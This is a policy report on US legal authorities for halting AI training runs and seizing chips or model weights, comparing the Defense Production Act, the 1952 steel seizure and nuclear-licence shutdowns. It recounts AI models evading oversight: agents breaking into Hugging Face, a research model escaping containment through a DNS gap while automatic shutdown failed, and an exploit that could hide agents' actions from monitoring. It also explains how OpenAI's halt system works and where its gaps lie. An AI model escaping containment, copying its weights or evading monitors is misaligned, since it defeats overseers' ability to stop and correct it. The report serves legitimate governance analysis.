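# Emergency powers to halt AI training runs and seize hardware

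## What an emergency halt or seizure would involve

An emergency power over AI development is a legal authority that lets a government official order a developer to stop training or using an AI model, or take control of the model and the computers that hold it, without the hearing that would ordinarily come first. The binding instruction is called an emergency order. Congress has given United States officials powers of this kind over nuclear plants, aircraft, mines, the electricity grid and banks, and bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would create them for AI. The proposed AI powers are aimed mainly at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which bills often define by the amount of computation used to train them.

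Whether such a power would work depends partly on engineering. An order to "stop the model" could mean several things, each involving different equipment and often a different company.

### A training run and the people who control it

A training run is the computation, done on many chips over weeks or months, that produces or improves an AI model. Most of the chips are graphics processors (GPUs) or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. A cluster is a group of chips wired together to work on one job. Clusters sit in data centers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data center construction by satellite, describes these in *AI data centers* as warehouses of specialized chips that draw as much power as small cities. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the leading site of mid-2024 at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projected 1.4 million for the most powerful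 site of 2026.

During a training run, the chips repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In pretraining, the early phase, the model usually learns to predict text from a huge stored collection. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, software grades the attempts, and the weights shift toward what scored well. By then the model is writing code, running searches and using other tools, so it can do harm before anyone has released it. Developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can resume the run from any of them, so a sudden stop loses only the work done since the last checkpoint.

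A model's weights are tiny compared with the hardware that produces them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that favors international limits on training, puts the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, at about one terabyte, an amount that fits on a portable drive.

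The developer writes the training software, holds the passwords and decides what runs, but it may not own the chips. Epoch AI's table of record-setting data centers lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 site and Anthropic as its user. A cloud provider that rents out machines often keeps access to them. CoreWeave, for example, advertises software that continuously checks every machine and automatically replaces failing ones while customers train. A provider with that much access could presumably cut a customer off, though it might not know which of the customer's files are weights. The building may belong to a third party. A landlord who controls the doors and the electricity can stop every job inside, including those of tenants who have nothing to do with the emergency.

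Epoch AI warns in its methodology that satellite images may not reveal who owns the chips at a site or who uses it. Officials who served an emergency order on the wrong company could lose hours.

### Suspension, shutdown and custody

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists three capacities that authorities might need: restricting training, restricting inference (running an existing model) and restricting post-training (training an existing model further). A statute needs a slightly different division, because the law treats stopping an activity very differently from seizing property.

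A suspension is an order to stop an activity temporarily while the owner keeps the property. Suspending a training run keeps the model from becoming more capable and stops whatever it was doing through its training tasks. The checkpoints stay where they were, so the developer can resume from the latest one when the order ends, which makes a mistaken suspension fairly easy to undo. But a developer that intends to disobey can load the checkpoint onto another cluster, and its staff can keep using the partly trained model unless the order also covers use.

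Shutting down a model in use is a separate job from halting training, and sometimes has separate controls. It matters even before a model's public release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's internal rules divide a model's life into research inside an isolated environment, use by the company's own staff outside that environment, and release to the public. At the staff stage, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. An emergency order that named only "training" would leave the model running with that access. An order that also covered staff use would still leave the weights in the company's hands and would not affect copies elsewhere.

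Custody is government control of chips or weights, whether officials guard them in place or take them away. Requisition goes further, in that the government takes the property for public use and pays for it. Custody of the weights keeps the developer from running or resuming the copies officials have found, but not any others. Barnett argues that nobody may be able to verify the deletion of every copy of a trained model, since weights are easy to duplicate and developers routinely save many checkpoints. He is writing about proof between rival states, but an American official who had seized a developer's drives would have the same doubt. Custody of the chips ends the run without the developer's help, but it also stops everything else on those machines, so Barnett treats powering off or disconnecting chips as a last resort. And since a few GPUs are enough to run a copied model, seizing even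 a cluster of 100,000 does not prevent the use of weights that have already been copied elsewhere.

### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

A frontier developer can stop its own work, and OpenAI did so more than once in 2026. After its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, the company paused frontier inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. The company conceded that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI could stop some jobs and leave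 others running, so an emergency order need not shut down a whole data center.

The September episode went less smoothly. On September 20 a research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of the restricted environments and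 the company had fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI planned to start a new run rather than resume the model that had reached the chatbot.

By November OpenAI had a faster way to halt a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. When that job next asks to run the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because temporarily stored permissions take that long to expire. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses by default. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier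 research jobs, while its public services have their own take-down arrangements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November 18 account of safeguards from training to release, also gives the 35-second figure.

So a halt is practicable, but the 35-second figure needs qualifying. It is counted from the decision to halt, and in September nearly all the lost time came after the alert. The system also works by cutting off output. A reinforcement-learning run cannot continue without output, but pretraining computes on stored text and may never request any, so someone would have to stop it another way. Cutting off output also might not end an ordinary file transfer that had already begun. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte of weights takes about two and a quarter hours to copy, which is slightly less time than the September run continued after a person had seen the alert. In 35 seconds,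 the same connection carries less than half a percent of the weights.

### Compelling a halt

All of these pauses were OpenAI's own choice, and other companies chose differently. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that Anthropic, in the same week of August, said it did not need to slow down. An official who disagreed with a company about that could ask its chief executive to slow down, but could not order it. Executive officials need authority from the Constitution or a statute, the principle on which the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. The government can ask a court for an injunction, but it generally has to name a law that the developer is breaking or about to break, and continuing a risky training run may not break any law.

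The cloud provider has a similar problem, because a paying customer could sue for breach of contract if the provider cut it off at an official's request. A binding order would give the provider a defense. Physical seizure would also be subject to the constitutional rules on searches and compensation.

A power that can stop a dangerous training run could also be used to ruin a company on thin evidence or to favor its competitor. Most of the drafting therefore goes into limits, which can be placed in any of the six parts that every emergency power has. OpenAI's internal arrangements, as OpenAI and 日本時事新聞 describe them, contain a rough version of each part.

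| Part | What a statute has to settle | OpenAI's own arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The facts an official must find before using the power | A highest-priority alert that staff cannot conclusively show to be false within 30 minutes |
| Decider | Who may issue the order, and whether anyone else must agree | The safety, security and research teams |
| Permitted actions | Suspension, shutdown, custody, or some of these | Pausing the activity |
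| Duration | How long the order lasts, and whether it lapses (ends automatically on a date fixed by law) | No fixed end; the September pause lasted until the company had fixed and tested its defenses |
| Review | Which court hears a challenge, how soon, and whether it may grant a stay (suspend the order while it hears the case) | An internal safety advisory group may check decisions; a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them |
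| Reporting | What officials must tell Congress, the company and the public | Any employee may propose an incident for publication; the advisory group settles disagreements |

The trigger is probably the hardest of these to write. Officials will often depend for evidence on the developer's own monitoring, which can miss things. Reuters reported in October that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards. A statute that required proof of an escape might allow an order only after the weights were gone, while one that required only suspicion would stop runs over false alarms. OpenAI's rule puts the burden on whoever wants to continue. That seems defensible for a suspension of a few days, from which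 the company can recover, but it is much harder to defend for seizing chips.

### The test case

Laws written for steel, uranium, foreign assets and failing banks are hard to compare in the abstract, so this report applies them all to one hypothetical emergency, called the test case.

A US developer is two months into training a frontier model on a leased cluster. The company has not deployed the model but uses it internally. Evidence suggests the model has copied some of its weights to an outside server. Officials know of no foreign party involved. They ask the company to stop, and it refuses. They want to halt the run, stop the internal use, and secure the checkpoints and, if necessary, the chips.

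Several of these facts are meant to make the case difficult. Because the model is undeployed, there is no sale, customer or export for a trade or consumer law to apply to. No foreign party is known to be involved, which makes it harder to use any power that Congress reserved for threats from abroad. Because the developer leases the cluster, taking custody of the chips would burden an owner who may have done nothing wrong, but that owner may be able to halt the run when the developer won't. Because the developer has refused, officials would also have to compel its engineers to use any switch like Control Room, or find a way to act without them.

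The evidence is also incomplete, because "some of its weights" could mean a useless fragment or nearly the whole model, and officials may not know which until they examine the outside server. That server belongs to neither the developer nor the cluster's owner, so an order addressed to those two would not cover it.

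## The Defense Production Act and the steel seizure of 1952

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the main federal law that lets a president direct private industry for national defense. Congress passed it less than three months after the Korean War began and has kept renewing it since, with a few gaps. President Biden used it to make AI developers report on their models, and in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic. The Act no longer includes the general power to seize property that it once did.

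### The power to requisition

Title II of the original Act let the president requisition equipment, supplies and component parts, along with the materials and facilities needed to make or run them. He first had to determine that the property was needed for national defense, that the need could not wait or be met from another source, and that he had exhausted every other way of getting the property on fair terms. The government then had to pay just compensation. An owner who thought the offer too low could take 75 percent of it and sue for more. A 1951 amendment added a separate procedure that let the government go to court to condemn real property such as factories.

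Congress let Title II expire in 1953. It dropped three other titles at the same time, on wages and prices, labor disputes, and credit, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Titles I, III and VII remain.

### The steel seizure

While American troops were fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union called a strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before it was due to start, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Daily operations changed little because Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents to manage the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure the next morning to Congress, which neither approved nor stopped it.

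Truman had chosen not to use three statutes. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 would have let him seek a court order forbidding the strike for up to 80 days. The Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed him to seize a plant that failed to fill a government order, but the government had to place the order first. The third was the Defense Production Act, but the government's lawyers told the courts that the act's seizure procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

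In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Black wrote for the Court that the power to order the seizure had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. He wrote that Truman's position as commander in chief did not entitle him to take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production.

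Lawyers now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Jackson, which sorts presidential acts into three categories. A president has the most power when he acts with Congress's express or implied authorization. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on circumstances than on legal theory. A president has the least power when he acts against the will of Congress, because he can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot take away. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had already set procedures for handling such a crisis and Truman had bypassed them.

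A president who seized AI chips today without a statute would probably argue that he was in the zone of twilight, since Congress has made no law on seizing AI hardware. Some of the justices who decided *Youngstown* in 1952 would have sympathized. Justice Clark voted against Truman only because Congress had prescribed procedures; he thought that without them a president could act alone in a grave emergency. The three dissenters would have upheld even the steel seizure. The developer's lawyers could answer that Congress once had a general requisition power in law and let it lapse. That is weaker evidence than the Court had in *Youngstown*, where it noted that Congress had considered and rejected adding a seizure power to the Taft-Hartley Act.

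The courts moved quickly, but the government still held the mills for eight weeks. A district judge ruled against the seizure at the end of April, and an appeals court immediately stayed his order until the Supreme Court could hear the case. An unlawful halt to a training run could also last eight weeks while the courts reviewed it.

### What Titles I and VII allow

Title I grants the government two main powers. The first lets it have its orders filled before those of other customers. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an agency can give a contract a DO or DX rating. The company must fill DO orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before all others, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software.

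The second power, allocation, is much broader. The president may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he thinks necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has described this as the sort of language that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". During the Korean War the government used the power to divide aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production.

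The conditions for using the Defense Production Act are loose. Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of "national defense", which now includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a further condition on Title I as a whole: the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would cause appreciable hardship in the civilian market. But the statute requires this finding only for controlling the general distribution of a material, so officials could argue that an order to a single data center doesn't need one. The president also doesn't have to decide in person, because Executive Order 13603 delegates the Title I powers to six agencies. Commerce, which covers most industrial goods, would presumably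 handle chips.

Section 705 of Title VII lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", take sworn testimony, and inspect a company's records and premises. Section 708 gives companies a defense against antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that developers could use such an agreement to pause larger training runs or set a common pace for them. This would help if a developer wanted to stop but feared its rivals would not, though it would not restrain a developer that refused to take part.

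### Moving computing power away from a training run

Title I does not expressly authorize the government to shut down a dangerous activity. An official might still try to stop a training run by assigning its chips to other work.

A priority contract is the simplest way to stop a training run. The Defense Department would place a DX-rated order for all of the cluster's machine time. The cluster's owner would have to put that order ahead of the developer's lease, and the run would stop for lack of chips. The government would have to pay for the time. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day.

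An allocation order would not require the government to buy anything. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met licensing conditions, or order the others to put different work ahead of potentially dangerous frontier models. The Act allows the allocation of facilities and services, which include data centers and cloud computing. Commerce's regulations offer stronger support, because under them an allocation directive can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or forbid it to use particular materials, services or facilities. In 1942 the War Production Board used a wartime statute with almost the same allocation language to close the country's nonessential gold mines.

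But in each past use of the power, someone else needed what the order took away. The Board closed the gold mines to free workers and machinery for mining copper and other war metals. Metal rationing during the Korean War supplied weapons plants. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to hold back exports of respirators and surgical gloves because American hospitals were short of them. The Institute's memorandum wrongly puts the last use of the power before the end of the Cold War. An official who halts a dangerous training run does not need the chips for anything. Commerce's regulations reserve allocation mainly for cases in which priority orders cannot meet defense needs, and the danger of a training run is not evidence of a shortage.

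A court might also doubt that Congress granted so large a power in such general words. Under the major questions doctrine, judges look for clear authorization before reading an ambiguous statute to give officials a power of great economic or political importance. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

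The argument for diverting computing power is therefore strongest when the government has a real use for it. An order diverting part of a cluster to trace a cyberattack would look like an ordinary use of Title I. If the government instead demanded all 100,000 chips and had no work for them, the order would look like a pretext, and a judge could expose it by asking what the chips were doing.

### Biden's reporting duty and the Pentagon's threat

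In October 2023, President Biden used Title VII in Executive Order 14110. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. Companies had to report their training runs and how they secured those runs, who owned and held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

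Republican officials and some industry groups questioned whether the Act could support this reporting duty. One objection was that the Act is about production rather than restriction, and another was that AI presented no national emergency. In a memorandum, the Institute for Law & AI judged these arguments legally dubious. It was more concerned that the duty was open-ended, since officials had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of defense industries. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before any court had settled the matter. The order gave nobody the power to stop a run, but officials would have learned in advance from the reports who held the weights. If they had to rely on section 705 today, they would have to request that information during the emergency.

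The Pentagon's threat in February 2026 was far more coercive. On the 24th, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The Pentagon had originally agreed to a contract that barred it from using Anthropic's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but in January Hegseth had directed that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

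Rozenshtein, writing the next day, assumed that Hegseth had Title I in mind and distinguished two demands he might make. The milder one was for Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product with the same weights on different terms, and that the allocation power lets a president set conditions. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of what it sold, so the government was demanding a product it offered to nobody. It is unclear whether the Act can force a company to supply a new product. Some agencies have assumed that it can, while Baker argues that Congress would have needed to say so plainly. Commerce's rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language arguably favored the government.

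The harsher demand would have been that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safety restrictions. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein compared this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge refused one of those attempts because Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which does grant a power to compel. But forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment, if courts treat a developer's training decisions as a form of expression.

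Anthropic refused, and the deadline passed without an order under the Act. President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein had already observed that such a label was hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic's technology was so essential that the government had to compel access to it. In June, the government did issue a binding order to Anthropic, using export controls.

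An order to halt training would not require the developer to make anything, so the dispute over new products would mostly disappear. The major questions objection would be stronger, because a halt is even further from the Act's usual purpose of getting goods to the government. The First Amendment question might remain, though an order prompted by a model's apparent escape would be easier to defend than one aimed at its values.

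### Safeguards, gaps and the December deadline

Under the Act, a company or person who willfully disobeys a Title I order or a section 705 demand faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would not trouble a company that spends millions of dollars a day on computing, though the prison term might worry an executive. Officials can also ask a federal court for an injunction, and a company that defied one would risk contempt.

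Section 707 is one of the Act's better features for an AI emergency, because it means nobody is liable for damages caused by obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later rules the order invalid. A cloud provider could cut off a paying customer on the day an order arrived, without first working out whether the order was lawful.

The developer has fewer protections. Officials can issue a Title I order without a judge's approval. The Act sets no deadline for a court to rule on a challenge and no time limit on a directive to a single company. A developer that objected would probably comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, as Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to do. Reporting requirements are also limited. The Act requires notice to Congress before the government makes loans above a total of $50 million, with some exceptions, but has no comparable rule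 for a Title I order. Congress relies mainly on periodic reports from the Defense Production Act Committee, an interagency body.

Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the last 40 years, the second in October and November 2025. Congress ended that lapse by extending those provisions to January 30, 2026, and the annual defense authorization act then extended them to September 30. In September, Congress passed a stopgap spending law with a clause, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), that moved the expiration date to December 11, 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48.

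As of December 5, the Act is in force with six days left. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported on December 3 that Senate leaders were preparing a package to combine another stopgap with the annual defense bill, though much about military funding remained unsettled. After a lapse, officials could no longer issue orders to companies under the Act, but four provisions would remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025): the ban on using the Act for wage and price controls, the liability protection for companies that obey orders, the rules on voluntary agreements, and the review of foreign investment.

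A longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), is pending. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, and it would extend the DPA to September 30, 2031. It would also limit the use of Title I to a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The published text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cap control of a material's general distribution at one year, with up to 180 days more if the president personally reports to Congress that defense needs require it. A draft amendment to the annual defense bill, on file with the House Rules Committee (2026), has the same cap. In an AI emergency, a president could meet the new requirement with little more than a signature, and the cap might not apply to an order aimed at one company.

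### The test case under the Act

The lack of a foreign party would be a serious obstacle under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but it does not matter under the Defense Production Act. The president or the commerce secretary could find that stopping the leak promotes the national defense, and a court would probably hesitate to second-guess that finding. The difficulty is in what the Defense Production Act would allow them to order.

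| What officials want | Closest power in the Act | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| To learn what the model copied | A section 705 demand to the developer, the cluster's owner and whoever hosts the outside server | Good, if the host is in the United States |
| To halt the run | An allocation directive or priority contract served on the cluster's owner | Possible, but open to challenge as a pretext |
| To stop internal use | A further directive covering the machines the staff use | Poor, since a few GPUs are enough and officials must find them |
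| To secure the checkpoints | None since Title II expired | No power to take them |
| To secure the chips | None since Title II expired | Officials may influence their use but not take possession |

Officials would do best to serve the order on the owner of the leased cluster rather than on the developer. The owner has no stake in the run beyond its rent, and section 707 protects it from liability if it obeys. The order might stop the run the same day. The developer would then go to court, where the government would have to explain what it needed the chips for. Meanwhile, the developer could resume the run on machines that the order did not name.

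A section 705 demand for information has a much firmer legal basis and might be more useful in the first hours. The government could use it to learn how much of the model the outside server held. The Act doesn't authorize the government to make the server's host delete the copy, though a host that learned what it was storing might agree to delete it.

Even Title II would have fitted the test case badly. Congress wrote it for a government short of equipment and supplies, so its first condition was that national defense needed the *use* of the property. Officials in the test case want to keep the weights from being used. They could perhaps claim to need the checkpoints as evidence of how the model got out, but that argument would be harder to make for the chips. Reviving the 1950 wording would leave the same doubt about whether the statute applied.

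## The Atomic Energy Act: suspending licenses and recapturing material

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 comes closer than the Defense Production Act to what officials would need in an AI emergency, because Congress wrote much of it to control a dangerous material rather than to obtain a scarce one. The Act requires a federal license to run a nuclear reactor and, generally, to hold "special nuclear material" (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over civilian licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, can suspend a license and, in some circumstances, take the material and send in its own people to run the plant.

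### Section 108 and the declaration it requires

Section 108 of the Act, titled *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency* in the U.S. Code, is the power that most resembles a seizure of chips and weights. It applies only when Congress has declared a state of war or national emergency. The NRC may then suspend any license if it judges this necessary to the common defense and security. During the emergency, it may also order the "recapture" of special nuclear material, order a licensed plant to operate, and order entry into a plant for either purpose. The government must pay just compensation for any damage this causes. The section sets no expiration date of its own and does not require the NRC to report to Congress or get a court's approval.

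The word "recapture" was literal in 1954, when the federal government owned all special nuclear material and distributed it to licensees. In 1959 Congress widened the recapture power by removing a phrase that had limited it to distributed material, and in 1964 it let companies own the material. An AI statute would apply to hardware that is already privately owned. If the government kept a cluster of 100,000 chips, at an assumed $30,000 each, it would owe the owner about $3 billion.

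The NRC and its predecessor appear never to have used section 108. Congress has not declared war since World War II (PBS, *Congress hasn't officially declared war since WWII*), so the section's war condition has never been met. Presidents declared the national emergencies of this period, and their declarations don't trigger the section. That includes the Korean War emergency, which President Truman declared and which was still in force when Congress passed the Act. The Brennan Center for Justice's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018) lists 136 statutory powers available in a national emergency, and only 13 of them require Congress to make the declaration, as section 108 does.

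### Orders that need no declaration

Section 186 of the Act allows much the same seizure without Congress. Once the NRC has revoked a license, it may immediately retake the licensee's special nuclear material. In cases that it finds "of extreme importance" to national defense or to public health and safety, it may recapture the material, or enter the plant and operate it, before going through the usual administrative procedures. The government must pay for its use of the plant. A licensee could argue that the NRC may act before those procedures only when it is revoking a license, since the section is about revocation, but the sentence granting this power contains no such limit.

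For ordinary dangers, the NRC uses a milder tool, an order to suspend operations immediately. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders*, an order must allege either a violation or "potentially hazardous conditions", so a licensee that has broken no rule can still receive one. The licensee can normally contest an order before it takes effect. The NRC can skip that step if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires immediate action, or that a violation was willful, but it must give its reasons.

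The licensee has 20 days to answer under oath and demand a hearing. It can challenge the order's immediate effect sooner by filing a motion with affidavits to show that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff must respond within five days, and the presiding officer generally rules within 15, according to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015). The licensee must produce evidence first, but the staff must persuade the officer that "adequate evidence" supports both the order and its immediate effect. An NRC licensing board held in 2005 that such evidence must be reliable and substantial but need not show that the charge is more likely true than false.

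Meanwhile, the plant stays shut. The presiding officer may not stay the order, and neither side can use subpoenas or discovery. Even if the officer sides with the licensee, the order remains in force until the commissioners decide otherwise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued that allowing live testimony posed no risk to the public, because the order would stay in place during any delay, but a utility could lose money every day of that delay. If the officer upholds the order's immediate effect, that is the agency's final decision on the point, and the licensee can go to court.

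Since 1991 the NRC has also been able to issue these orders to people who hold no license but whose conduct falls within its jurisdiction. In January 2006 it barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, from the industry for five years, accusing him of helping to submit information he knew was inaccurate. An AI regulator with a similar power could issue orders to individual engineers.

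### Five reactors in March 1979

On March 8, 1979, the owner of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania told NRC staff about an error in the computer program used to design its pipes. The program let some earthquake forces cancel out when it added them, so pipes that passed its checks might fail in an earthquake. The engineering firm Stone and Webster had used the same version for the Surry plant in Virginia. Beaver Valley's owner stopped the reactor on March 9, and NRC staff spent the next three days at the firm's offices checking designs.

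On March 13, 1979, Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor office, ordered five reactors to shut down or stay shut: Beaver Valley 1, Surry 1 and 2, FitzPatrick in New York, and Maine Yankee. The order for Surry 1 gave the utility 48 hours to reach cold shutdown (Denton, 1979). Surry 2 was already idle for repairs.

The NRC had no reason to expect an earthquake that month. Denton later testified that each site had roughly a 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an earthquake stronger than the plants were designed for. Even at the higher rate, the chance over ten weeks is about 1 in 5,000. But the NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* explained that one earthquake could both break a reactor's cooling system and disable the emergency cooling meant to deal with the break. So the NRC acted on a small chance of a very large accident. An AI regulator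 might want to do the same, but it would have no record comparable to a century of earthquake data for estimating the odds.

The reviews took much longer than the decision to shut down. The NRC lifted Maine Yankee's order on May 24, after ten weeks. It had at first thought the error there was extensive, but the error turned out to affect 19 pipe lines. FitzPatrick's order lasted until August 14, Beaver Valley's also ended in August, and the NRC let Surry 1 run again on August 22, more than five months after shutting it down. Several other reactors with the same error, mostly in fewer pipes, kept running while their owners redid the calculations. Neither Maine Yankee's owner nor anyone else asked for a hearing on its shutdown, according to the NRC's order ending it. The owner may have concluded that fixing the pipes was quicker than contesting the order.

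The NRC formally notified Congress of the piping error after ordering the shutdowns, through the list of "abnormal occurrences" it sent each quarter at the time. *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience* (Scott, Queener and Kukielka, 1981) lists the error as one of seven such occurrences at commercial plants in 1979. Another was the accident at Three Mile Island, 15 days after the shutdown orders.

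### Peach Bottom, 1987

The second shutdown followed a tip to the NRC on March 24, 1987, that control room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. A week later the NRC ordered Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours; Unit 2 was already down for refueling. Staff on some shifts had slept or been inattentive at times for at least five months, and managers knew or should have known, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987).

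Although nothing had gone wrong with the reactor, the NRC's executive director for operations, Victor Stello, wrote that he no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run it safely, and that continued operation was therefore an immediate threat to the public. An AI regulator could use the same reasoning against a developer whose staff had been ignoring security alerts, without proving that a model had done any harm. The standard also leaves a lot to the official's judgment. Lochbaum (2018), in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, points out that when security guards at the same plant were found asleep in 2007, the NRC neither shut it down nor fined its owner.

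The commissioners voted 3-0 to lift the order in April 1989, two years after it began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Unit 2 stayed shut until May 22 of that year and Unit 3 until December 11. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the restart in *Nuclear Regulation* (1989). It thought the NRC's actions were reasonable but found that the agency had no criteria for what it or a utility should do after a shutdown. Losing its main product for two years could put an AI company out of business, so a statute that copied this power would need a test for ending an order as well as for issuing one.

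### Why uranium is easier to recapture than a model

The nuclear scheme works partly because the NRC knows who has what before an emergency starts. Licensees must measure and account for their special nuclear material. The NRC also stations inspectors at operating plants, of which there are few (67 held operating licenses at the end of 1979). Removing enriched uranium from a plant also stops the licensee from using it.

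Large clusters share some of these features. A site with 100,000 chips is expensive and visible from orbit, and a statute could require its owner to get a license and admit inspectors. But companies, universities and people who play video games all own GPUs, and nobody needs a federal license to keep one at home. A register of large clusters would help officials stop a training run, but it would probably miss the few machines needed to run a copied model.

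The Act's scheme fits model weights poorly. An inventory can reveal that uranium has been stolen, but it would not reveal that someone had copied a checkpoint, because the original stays in place.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. It treats NRC licensing as one model for approving AI systems and requiring safeguards against leaks. It cites the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but not for seizing anything. Mark and Scher also worry that agency procedure may be too slow for AI. That is a fair concern about writing rules, but in 1979 the NRC ordered shutdowns within five days of hearing of a problem.

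The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the broader idea of treating AI as a nonproliferation problem. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already too widespread for such controls to work, and that confining AI to a few companies would make society more fragile. Because they are objecting to permanent restrictions, their argument is weaker against a short suspension at one company, but it does count against the licensing system that a nuclear-style suspension would depend on.

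The government has also tried to use the Act to contain information. In *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge in March 1979 barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. American courts almost never allow this kind of ban before publication, called a prior restraint. The ban held for about six months, until a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article.

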